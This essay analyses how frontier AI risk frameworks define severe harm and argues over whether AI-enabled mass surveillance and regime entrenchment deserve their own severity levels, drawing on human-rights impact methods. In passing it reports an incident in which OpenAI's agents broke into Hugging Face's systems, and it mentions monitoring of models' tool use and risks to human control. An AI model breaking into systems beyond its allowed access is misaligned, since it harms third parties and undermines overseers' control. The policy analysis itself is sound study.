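# Severity levels for AI surveillance harms that are not counted in deaths

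## How AI risk frameworks define severe harm, and why surveillance does not register

A frontier framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for in its most advanced models and sets out what it will do once a model has them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and its competitor Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act among the laws that used company frameworks as a foundation. A company's early decision about which harms to call severe can therefore influence legislation as well as its own policy.

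OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. Those units suit a released pathogen or a crippled power grid but fit mass surveillance poorly. Mass surveillance is the monitoring of a whole population or group rather than named suspects, and AI makes it cheaper because a model can read, translate and sort far more material than a staff of analysts could. A government that uses it to find and silence critics could end political freedom in a country for decades while killing few people and destroying no property. Whether that outcome counts as severe, and at which level, depends first on how developers build their frameworks.

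### Severity, likelihood and capability thresholds

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. Risk analysts often multiply severity by likelihood, so a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 10,000 deaths counts as ten expected deaths a year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead uses severity as a threshold. It lists a capability as a Tracked Category only if the capability could plausibly lead to severe harm and also passes four other tests. A capability whose worst outcome falls below that threshold is left off the list, however likely that outcome is.

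Likelihood comes in afterwards, through capability thresholds, which are descriptions of abilities that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI first writes a threat model for each category, an account of how someone could get from the capability to the harm. It then uses the threat model to define the threshold as something a model might do, or help a person do, that would meaningfully raise the risk, and tests new models for signs of that ability. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the threat models and recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations.

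Each category has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must apply safeguards during development too, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

High and Critical are thus levels of capability. OpenAI sets a single severity threshold, and both levels lie above it. Anyone who wants to add surveillance to this structure would have to show that the harm meets the threshold, and then describe what a model at each level could do.

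Whether a risk framework has a severity level for a harm can affect how a company handles a model, as the case of Astra illustrates. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI judged the model to be possibly Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the strictest security rules for all work on Astra and automated monitoring whenever it used tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring required computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the computing it covers. The company had also paused some training for two weeks, partly because of a separate incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It restarted its largest planned training run only on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI's framework has no comparable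 threshold for a model that makes mass surveillance easier, so that ability would not by itself trigger any of these steps.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's original policy similarly paired capability levels with required protections, called AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in effect from 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has main chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with notes on the old levels in an appendix.

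### The figures that define severe harm

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and says it deals with lesser harms elsewhere in its safety work.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains the second definition, which uses much lower figures. The document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and as its public summary under the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European code is based on a concept of systemic risk that also covers fundamental rights.

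| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2025 | May 2026 |
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Compliance with frontier AI laws |
| Harm to people | Death or grave injury of thousands | More than 50 fatalities |
| Harm in money | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | $1 billion of property damage or losses |
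| Must it come from a single incident? | No such condition | Yes, for these figures |
| Risk areas | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the first column's older thresholds are 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money than those in the second. Each pair of figures also suggests how much financial loss is considered as bad as one casualty. This comes to about $100 million per person killed or gravely injured in the first column and $20 million per death in the second. OpenAI does not state such a rate, and the figures may only be separate triggers. But a developer that sets thresholds in both deaths and dollars has compared unlike harms, at least roughly.

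The lower figures of 2026 help less with surveillance than one might expect. The 50-death threshold still measures harm in deaths, and the single-incident condition is a poor fit for harm that builds up over years across a whole population. However, OpenAI presents the figures as included in its definition of systemic risk, so the definition may also cover other harms. One of its four risk areas, harmful manipulation, is openly political and lists influence operations, interference in elections and campaigns to "undermine democratic processes".

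The manipulation category is the nearest thing to a precedent, but so far a weak one. OpenAI has written three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to watch for misuse after release, because it considers tests before release a poor way to catch influence operations. Surveillance is not one of the four areas.

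The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a Persuasion category with its own Critical threshold. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 because persuasion risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm, a change Fortune reported at the time in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, rejected this argument in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Advocates of a surveillance category would face the same criteria and would have no earlier threshold to restore.

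The severity bar that OpenAI set in April 2025 appears to be still in force. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described a rewrite in progress. But when OpenAI rated Astra on 1 September, it applied the 2025 Critical threshold almost word for word. On 5 November it also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws whose predecessor it had rated High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. No new version of the framework seems to have appeared by the end of November. The changes OpenAI outlined in August concern monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security, and it announced no plan to widen the range of harms the framework covers.

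### The levels that surveillance would have to match

Anyone who proposes a High or Critical level for surveillance will have to justify it by comparison with the existing ones. OpenAI attaches a harm to each level, shown here for biology and cybersecurity. A Class A agent is a pathogen in the most dangerous group listed by the CDC, the United States' public health agency. A zero-day exploit is a way to attack a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

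| Level | What the model can do | Harm attached | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating a known threat | Terror attacks with known agents by non-state groups become significantly more likely and more frequent | Tighten security; put safeguards against misuse in place before release |
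| Biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new Class A agent; or, with tools, carry out the full making of a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Millions of deaths and significant disruption of public life, with few defences available to society | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
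| Cybersecurity, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | A larger volume of existing kinds of attack, which may upset the balance between attackers and defenders | Tighten security; guard against misuse in external release and against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal use |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help; or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Catastrophe caused by a single actor who hacks military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

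Only one of the four entries contains a number of deaths. OpenAI gives no casualty or dollar figures for the two cyber levels, so readers have to take it on trust that a shifted balance between attackers and defenders, or a hacked industrial system, would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The third tracked category, AI self-improvement, is even less tied to deaths or damage. The harm given for its Critical level is that new capabilities could emerge faster than OpenAI's oversight can identify the risks, including risks to human control of the system.

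So OpenAI already accepts some shifts in the balance of power as severe harms, provided it can see how they could lead to mass death or vast financial losses. This makes the case for a surveillance level easier in one respect, since its description would not need a death toll. The path to severe harm is harder to show, because several steps separate a model that reads messages from the loss of political freedom, whereas a new pathogen is a short step from millions of deaths. The loss of political freedom is also not measured in deaths.

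### From monitoring to longer rule

The usual account of how surveillance does political harm has five steps: monitoring, self-censorship, targeted punishment, a weaker opposition and longer rule by the government in power. Each step is supposed to lead to the next, but any of these links can fail in a given country. A hypothetical case can show what a count of deaths and dollars would include at each step.

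In a country of 20 million adults who each send 30 messages a day, the government would need 200,000 analysts, each reading 3,000 messages a day, to read everything. It will not hire that many, but with a capable model it no longer needs them. This monitoring intrudes on every adult in the country, but nobody dies of it. It doesn't register as economic damage either, because the state's spending on software and computing appears in the accounts as income for the suppliers.

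People who suspect that someone is reading their messages may give up lawful speech, reading, association or protest because they fear being watched. This chilling effect leaves very little to count, because it consists of things that did not happen, such as articles nobody wrote and meetings nobody attended. It also depends more on what people believe about surveillance than on how much of it takes place. A rumour of total monitoring can silence people whom the state cannot watch, while secret monitoring has no such effect until people learn of it. Even a precise measure of what a model can do would therefore be a rough guide to the harm at this step.

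Punishing people identified through surveillance might cause deaths or financial losses, but counting these can give a misleading measure of the harm. Suppose a protest movement has 200 organisers. A government that does not know who they are arrests 20,000 demonstrators. If each loses $10,000 a year in income for five years, the losses come to $1 billion, which is the figure in OpenAI's compliance framework (supposing that lost income counts and that the arrests are one incident). A government with good surveillance arrests the 200 organisers before the first march, and the protest never takes place. This does more damage to political freedom, but the losses come to only $10 million, one per cent of the first government's total. More accurate surveillance lets a government get the same result with less visible force.

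The opposition weakens when the organisers are gone and others keep quiet. Parties find fewer recruits and journalists lose their sources. Citizens who dislike the government cannot tell how many of their neighbours agree with them, so each has less reason to take a risk. Together they have lost the ability to act collectively, but no single person can file a claim for that loss, and the economy may do well in the meantime.

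The last step is regime entrenchment, a fall in the chance that those in power can be removed or made to share power. Suppose the government in the example had a 10 per cent chance of losing office in any year, and surveillance cuts this to 2 per cent. If the yearly chance stays constant, the government's expected remaining time in office is one divided by that chance, so it rises from 10 years to 50. For 20 million adults, that means an average of 40 more years under the same government. This harm has no specific date because it is a change in probability, and even a historian writing afterwards could not be sure that the government would otherwise have fallen.

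Lock-in is entrenchment taken much further, to the point where a political order is extremely hard to change for a very long time. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of losing power each year has about a 13 per cent chance of surviving a century. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, its chance of surviving a century is about 90 per cent. The steps towards lock-in can also reinforce one another, since a government that stays in power longer has more time to extend its monitoring and train the officials who run it.

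Responsibility is also spread across several actors. The compliance framework covers risks to which a model would "materially contribute". In the invented country, the model contributes at the first step, when it reads and sorts messages. Police, prosecutors and courts carry out the later steps over years, and many of their decisions may be lawful under local rules. To estimate the likelihood of the outcome before releasing a model, a developer would have to predict how all of them would act.

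Some uses of surveillance would already count as severe. If a government uses it to find the members of a minority and murders thousands of them, the outcome is severe under both of OpenAI's definitions, and the torture of thousands would presumably count as grave injury under the older one. In those cases, the killing or torture determines the severity. A government with the same tools and the same control over its people would fall below the thresholds in both definitions if it had frightened them so thoroughly that it rarely needed to hurt anyone.

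## The case for counting only deaths and economic damage

Those who want to count only deaths and economic damage can agree that a government may end political freedom without causing enough of either to reach a threshold. They argue that a frontier framework is for the few harms that justify a drastic response. OpenAI's framework, for example, commits the company to hold back a release or halt development when a model crosses a threshold. A company that responded this way to every serious harm would either stop work constantly or weaken the response until it protected nobody from a pandemic. On this view, mass surveillance could be as bad as a pandemic and still belong in another policy, with other tools.

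The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is the industry's fullest account of this reasoning. The Forum is a trade body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many developers already have policies for a broad range of AI risks, and frontier AI frameworks add scrutiny for the few extreme risks that ordinary risk management may not handle. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly said it sharpened its capability levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

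### Surveillance against OpenAI's five criteria

A capability normally has to create a risk that passes all five of OpenAI's criteria before the company makes it a Tracked Category.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path, enabled by frontier AI, to a severe harm | Meets it, if lost political freedom can count as severe |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm | Disputed |
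| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in severe harm as OpenAI defines it | Fails, unless the surveillance leads to mass death or injury |
| Net new | An outcome out of reach, at that scale or cost or for that actor, with tools available as of about 2021 | Disputed, but strong on cost |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harms that people feel at once, or that are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Fails the first half; may meet the second |

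The severity criterion measures harm in deaths and economic damage, so it cannot be used to show that these are the right measures. Surveillance could still meet the criterion, because OpenAI asks for only one plausible threat model that ends in severe harm, and surveillance used to murder members of a minority would qualify. But OpenAI would then design its thresholds and safeguards around the killing rather than the loss of political freedom.

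Plausibility is easier. OpenAI requires a path that someone can identify, and the five steps from monitoring to longer rule are such a path.

The best argument for keeping the present list is that the harms on it are easier to measure than surveillance harms. To test for biological risk, OpenAI checks how well a model helps at five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release. An evaluator could build similar tests for surveillance tasks, such as translating intercepted messages, linking anonymous accounts to named people, or ranking people by their hostility to the government. But banks use much the same skills to sort complaints and detect fraud, so nearly every capable model might score well, and OpenAI would learn little about which one needed stronger safeguards. The damage would also depend heavily on who bought the model and what the courts in that country allowed.

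Cybersecurity has a similar problem, since the ability to find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI deals with this by setting a level of difficulty. A surveillance threshold could likewise specify how many people a model can identify, how accurately and how cheaply. Evaluators could measure all of that, but they would still have to show that a higher score meant a greater danger to political freedom.

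Whether surveillance is net new depends on how one describes the outcome. In the invented country of 20 million adults, the 200,000 analysts needed to read every message would cost $2 billion a year at $10,000 each. If an average message is 50 tokens (word fragments) long, a language model that costs 10 cents per million tokens could read all 600 million daily messages for $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year. Collecting the messages and acting on the results would cost more, but even a bill ten times as large would be a small fraction of the analysts' wages.

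OpenAI's wording covers outcomes that are new in scale, in cost or in who can bring them about. By that standard, reading a whole country's messages for the price of a small office is probably net new. A sceptic can reply that dictatorships kept themselves in power with informers and paper files long before 2021, so the outcome is old even if the method is cheap. But that reasoning would also exclude biological attacks, because terrorists used biological agents before 2021. OpenAI tracks biology because a model might let novices do what once took experts.

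### Slow harm and the last criterion

Entrenchment builds up over years, so it does not meet the "instantaneous" half of OpenAI's last criterion. Whether it meets the other half depends on what counts as a remedy. If a harm is beyond remedy whenever its victims cannot get back what they lost, entrenchment qualifies, because nobody can return the decades in which people could not speak or vote freely. But most serious harms would also qualify, including wrongful imprisonment and the loss of a limb. A stricter reading requires that the society itself cannot recover. Countries have regained their freedom after long dictatorships, so whether entrenchment qualifies on this reading depends on how often that happens and how long it takes.

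The reason for having such a criterion may matter more than its wording. A company can watch for a harm and react if there is time to correct it, but otherwise it has to prepare in advance. Slow entrenchment may leave less time than it seems to, because surveillance weakens the journalists, judges and opposition parties who would normally correct the harm, and each year of delay may leave them less able to act. A developer that waits for clear evidence of lost freedom could withdraw its model too late to help anyone.

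OpenAI has not insisted on proof of permanence elsewhere. It called the risk from AI self-improvement "potentially irremediable" when explaining why it tracks it, and a government that nobody can remove would also meet that standard.

### Whether governments agree on the danger

According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks are most useful for risks with four features:

- **Heightened marginal risk:** the model adds danger beyond what existing tools of similar effectiveness allow.
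- **Severity and scale:** the harm could be severe for many people, or cause economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
- **Credibility:** there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely.
- **Velocity and irreversibility:** the effects could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible, typically without enough warning for developers to respond.

Surveillance meets these criteria a little better than OpenAI's, because they don't require harm to be measurable and it only has to be "potentially irreversible". It does worse on warning, since a government that builds a monitoring system over several years gives outsiders many signs of what it is doing. It may also do worse on marginal risk, because a government that one developer turns away can do much of the same work with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

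The Forum concedes that developers share no standard numerical definition of severity, and it offers two official definitions as illustrations. Britain's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The definition used by FEMA, the American disaster agency, also includes extraordinary disruption that severely affects national morale or government functions. FEMA had sudden emergencies in mind, so its definition does not easily cover a government that watches its own citizens. But it shows that a working definition of catastrophe can include more than deaths and money.

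The Forum adds an argument that is missing from OpenAI's criteria. It says that governments in different jurisdictions generally acknowledge the risks in the frameworks, and that international law sometimes reflects this, whereas cultural factors may shape how people see other AI risks. This matters to companies that sell the same model in dozens of countries. No government publicly defends releasing a plague, but many defend extensive surveillance as protection against crime and terrorism, and their citizens disagree about how much of it to accept. Engineers can test whether a safeguard stops a model from helping with a nerve agent, but they have no test for how much privacy a society should give up for safety.

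This argument relies too heavily on agreement among governments. Governments acknowledge the danger of bioterrorism partly because they would be among its victims. When a government monitors its own population, it is doing the harm, so its approval is weak evidence that the harm is small. Agreement on cyberattacks is also weaker than it appears, since governments that condemn them carry out their own.

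Some risks on the Forum's list also lack a long record of international agreement. Its third area, after weapons and cyberattacks, is autonomous behaviour by AI systems, which the Forum describes as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment. Broad agreement makes companies more likely to keep to a threshold and regulators more likely to enforce it, but it is a much poorer guide to how bad the outcome would be.

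### Whether numbers are harder to bend

A company that rates its own models has a commercial reason to rate them leniently. A threshold such as thousands of deaths leaves it less room to do so, because people who disagree about politics can still agree on how many people died. "Grave damage to political freedom" might mean one closed newspaper or the end of elections. A company could insist on the second meaning when a large customer was involved, while campaigners could apply the phrase to any police database they disliked.

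In practice, the figures contribute little to this. OpenAI's cyber levels contain no number of deaths, and OpenAI explained Astra's Critical rating by what the model could do. A surveillance level could also be defined by what a model can do, but its authors would have to justify the link between the ability and the harm, which OpenAI's cyber levels do not do.

Other companies' frameworks are no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company will accept, stated as both a probability and a severity of harm. Many thresholds used words such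 as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The researchers scored written commitments rather than conduct, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

OpenAI defines severity with numbers but sets no number for probability, promising only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It may also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. Before doing so, it must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit the change, but protections can still weaken while the definition of severe harm stays the same.

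Vague language is still harmful. If existing thresholds are already loose, a loosely worded political one would make matters worse. But the points above undercut the idea that a death count keeps companies honest under the present system. Stelling and colleagues make a more modest argument for explicit limits, that outsiders can see when a company relaxes them. A precise description of a surveillance capability would offer the same advantage without a death toll.

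### Whether companies should grade governments

The most principled objection to a surveillance level is that developers lack the authority to apply it. To decide that a model threatened political freedom, a developer would have to judge whether a country's courts were independent, its elections fair and its police restrained. Few people would want a handful of American executives, who are unelected and count governments among their customers, to make these judgments for the rest of the world.

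OpenAI has partly taken this position. In the principles accompanying *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI says that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body". The company wants accountable democratic institutions, not a small group of private actors, to decide how governments use AI. In explaining its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI also said that it did not want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That remark was about models deciding which instructions to obey, but the same concern applies to severity scales.

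Yet the same national security principles require OpenAI to judge whether governments answer to their publics and act within the rule of law, because it leaves decisions about the use of force and intrusions on privacy only to governments that do. When it chooses partners, the company also considers democratic governance, respect for human rights and meaningful oversight, and it may suspend or end a partnership that goes wrong. It refuses to support mass domestic surveillance for any partner.

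The Preparedness Framework involves similar judgements, because OpenAI can show that its safeguards are adequate by arguing that the people who get access to a model will not misuse it. A surveillance level would probably depend on such arguments more than a biological one does, because police forces have lawful reasons to search messages. But the level itself would describe a model, not a country. Deferring to democratic institutions also helps least where surveillance has already weakened them.

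A company that judges a government's conduct can lose that government as a customer. The Intercept (2026) reported that Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed because the company could not get bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons into its contract. President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months, and OpenAI then made its own deal. The episode supports the fear that companies would weaken a political threshold to keep a customer. It does not show that they would resist pressure any better without such a threshold, because the pressure on Anthropic came in a contract negotiation, where no severity level was at stake.

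### Moving political harm to other policies

If surveillance doesn't belong in the framework, it has to be handled elsewhere, and OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the precedent. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, graded persuasion, a largely political danger, from low to critical without counting deaths. In the wording thezvi quotes, a model was Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

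In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and assigned the risk to the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The company also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work on C2PA, a standard for recording where digital content comes from, and on state bills in Florida and California.

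Counting only deaths and economic damage makes sense because other harms can be hard to identify before a model is released. A persuasive paragraph may be an advertisement or part of a foreign influence campaign, and a company can often tell which only by seeing who sends it and how widely. Similarly, the ability to summarise messages is harmless until someone uses it to monitor a population.

OpenAI already has rules on surveillance outside the framework. Its Model Spec, published in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), said that OpenAI's models should never facilitate "critical and high severity harms", and named mass surveillance together with torture, terrorism and biological and nuclear weapons. (OpenAI reorganised the document around five values a year later, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.) The list also includes human trafficking and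 child abuse, which OpenAI treats as grave without testing each new model for a capability threshold, so critics would be reading too much into it if they quoted it as an admission that surveillance is as severe as the harms in the framework. But the list does make it hard to argue that surveillance is a minor matter for the privacy team.

The Model Spec tells a model what to refuse, but it does not commit OpenAI to test whether a new model makes mass surveillance far cheaper, or to delay a release if it does. OpenAI also acknowledged in the 2025 text that its production models did not yet fully follow the document. When describing its Pentagon agreement, OpenAI said that other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, and that its own approach gave better protection. If usage policies alone are too weak for national security work, they are a doubtful replacement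 for surveillance thresholds.

Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a July 2026 paper by the risk researcher Andrew Maynard, describes persuasion as having become an orphan risk, meaning one that matters to society but falls outside what companies have organised themselves to manage. Maynard, who reworked the paper from an earlier draft by Anthropic's model Fable 5, compared safety and compliance documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. He argues that after April 2025 OpenAI still did real work on persuasion, but at its own discretion, with no published thresholds, no responses promised in advance and no public record of successive versions. The first two criticisms hold, but the third is too strong for the Model Spec, which OpenAI publishes in dated editions.

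OpenAI's compliance framework brought persuasion back in May 2026 as harmful manipulation. Regulators had begun to influence the list of risks by then, and Maynard sees little evidence that the danger itself had suddenly grown. The compliance framework sets no capability tiers for it, and OpenAI said on publication that the Preparedness Framework, which still leaves persuasion out, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

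Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks a company includes in a framework it writes for itself: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. His main example is manipulation, but surveillance could fail all four. Its political effects are hard to measure and do not fit the definition of severe harm. Outsiders can rarely audit classified government work, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a refusal can hurt a company. Failing these filters does not show whether a risk is small or merely awkward for the company.

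OpenAI's Research Categories cover capabilities that miss one or more of its five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The company has committed to developing threat models and tests for them and to publishing summaries where it can. It put nuclear and radiological risks there in 2025, partly because it could not fully study them outside classified settings. Surveillance would fit for similar reasons, and OpenAI could start studying it without rating any government. But OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category, and a Research Category must still have the potential for severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

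## Grading surveillance by the rights it violates

OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. Under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should look for harm it may do to people's rights and deal with the most severe harm first. A harm can be severe under the Principles even if nobody dies or loses money.

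### Scale, scope and irremediability

According to the official commentary, which Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces, companies should judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is for the people affected, and scope is how many of them there are. Irremediability is the extent to which they cannot be restored to the position they were in before the harm.

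Surveillance can rate high on scale, scope or irremediability and low on the others. If the secret police read one journalist's messages and jail her source, the scale is high but the scope is tiny. If they read the messages of 20 million adults who never learn of it, the scope is a whole country, though the harm to each person may be small. Years without a free election rate high on irremediability, even if the next election is fair.

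The Principles contain no formula for combining the three criteria. On the usual reading, meeting one is enough, so the torture of a single prisoner is severe even though it affects only one person. Slight harm to many people is harder to classify. Few would call it severe if a state read one harmless message from each of a million people, and the Principles contain no threshold at which small intrusions add up to a grave one.

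A company that cannot address all its impacts at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irreparable if it waited. Surveillance that gradually weakens courts and newspapers would therefore move up a company's list, whereas OpenAI's last criterion gives more weight to sudden harms.

The commentary also treats severity as relative to the company's other impacts on human rights. The drafters wanted to help each company rank its own problems, not to set a level of severity that a regulator could compare with a pandemic.

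### A catastrophic level for democratic society

Leslie, Burr and colleagues turned these criteria into a points system in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (2021). They wrote it at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as a proposal for the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union. In its central impact assessment, known as HUDERIA, an assessor first assumes the worst case and assigns each possible harm one of four levels of gravity.

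| Gravity | Points | Harm to people | Harm to the political order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 4 | Loss of life, irreversible injury, loss of liberty, or loss of the welfare of whole groups | Catastrophic harm to democratic society, the rule of law or the preconditions of democratic life |
| Critical | 3 | Significant and enduring damage to dignity, autonomy or integrity | Significant and enduring damage to democratic society or a just legal order |
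| Serious | 2 | Temporary damage to the same things | Temporary damage to the same things, or harm to the information environment |
| Moderate or minor | 1 | No significant, enduring or temporary damage | No significant, enduring or temporary damage |

The top level therefore includes harm to democratic society alongside loss of life, with no minimum number of victims. But its wording is circular, because it counts harm to democracy as catastrophic only if the harm is catastrophic. The table has no example to help an assessor decide whether a rigged election is enough.

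Leslie and colleagues then add points for the number of people affected: 0.5 for up to 10,000 people, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than a million. The severity score is the sum of these points and the gravity score. Adding 1 to 4 points for likelihood gives a risk index between 2.5 and 10.

Suppose a developer is assessing a system that could end free political life in the invented country of 20 million adults. The system gets 4 points for gravity and 2 for the number of people affected, for a severity of 6, the maximum. If the developer thinks the outcome is unlikely, the risk index is 7 (high). If the developer thinks it is possible, the index is 8 (very high), and the developer should consult experts and affected people on whether it can make the risk tolerable at all.

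This index only determines how much further work a project needs. In the later full assessment, Leslie and colleagues follow UN guidance by excluding likelihood from severity or treating it as secondary. This prevents a company from making a grave harm look minor by calling it improbable.

The full assessment also considers whether people can recover, and political harm ranks a little lower on this measure. Leslie and colleagues put death and lasting illness in the worst class, for harms that people may never overcome. The next class is for harms that people can overcome, but with serious difficulty and lasting effects. It includes economic loss, lost social trust and declining confidence in the legal order.

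Guidance from the French data protection authority, the CNIL, grades privacy harm as negligible, limited, significant or maximum, depending on how hard a person would find it to overcome the consequences. Irritation is negligible, stress and fear are limited, and lasting illness or death is maximum. This scale works well for a leak of hospital records, where the total harm is roughly the sum of the harm to each patient, but poorly for a chilling effect, because it grades each person's slight fear as limited and doesn't count what they lose as a group.

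Leslie and colleagues try to catch such effects by asking about cumulative impact, but they assign no points to the answers. One of their examples is software that matches faces to pictures taken from social media. It could add to the distrust that careless companies have already created, and so have a wider chilling effect on the open communication that democracy needs.

The Council of Europe kept the criteria but dropped the points when it adopted its own version. The guidance on determining risk in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) has no table of gravity levels, and users may combine scale, scope, reversibility and probability by formula, matrix or judgement. When human rights are at stake, the Council suggests considering both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it instead suggests considering whether the effects on people,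 institutions and society are widespread and long-lasting.

The separate test for democracy fits regime entrenchment better than anything in the 2021 proposal, because an assessor does not have to find a badly hurt individual. But the guidance is voluntary, and it lets developers choose their own method, which makes the results hard to compare. Two developers could both follow it and assign different levels to the same surveillance product.

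### Degrees of interference with a right

Malgieri and Santos (2025) argue in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* that interference with a right comes in degrees, even though a court finds either that a state violated the right or that it did not. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with that person's private life. Filming the person is worse, filming through a living-room window is worse still, and filming in the toilet is among the most intense interferences. At some point on this scale, a judge would find a violation.

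European courts already rank surveillance by how seriously it interferes with people's rights. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that laws making telecoms companies keep their customers' traffic and location data interfered so seriously that only the fight against serious crime could justify them. In *Ministerio Fiscal* (2018), Spanish police wanted the names of people whose SIM cards had been used in a stolen phone. The court considered this a lesser interference, which the investigation of ordinary crime could justify, because the names revealed little about anyone's private life. Neither ruling depended on proof that the surveillance had injured anyone.

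Malgieri and Santos object to measuring only economic and medical harm, because doing so implies that a violation without such harm does not matter. They were writing about European law, but the criticism also applies to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. They propose three groups of parameters, each of which an assessor rates as low, medium or high. The last column below adds a difficulty that would arise in applying each group in a country where the government does the monitoring.

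| Group | What the assessor considers | Difficulty with a government that monitors its people |
|---|---|---|
| The breach in law | How the law ranks the breach; how long, widespread and reversible it is; how many rules it breaks | The government may have changed the law first |
| Perception | How society, the affected groups and individuals see it | People may not know of the monitoring, or may be afraid to answer |
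| Consequences in people's lives | Money and time lost; numbers affected; reversibility; health, opportunities and social standing | A chilling effect leaves little to record |

The legal parameters are the most problematic. Malgieri and Santos start from breaches of existing rules, which works in the EU because courts can strike down a national law that permits too much. Elsewhere, an assessor would have to rely on international human rights law instead. They acknowledge that counting broken rules can also mislead. A company that fails to tell users they can withdraw their consent breaches at least four provisions of EU data protection law with that one omission.

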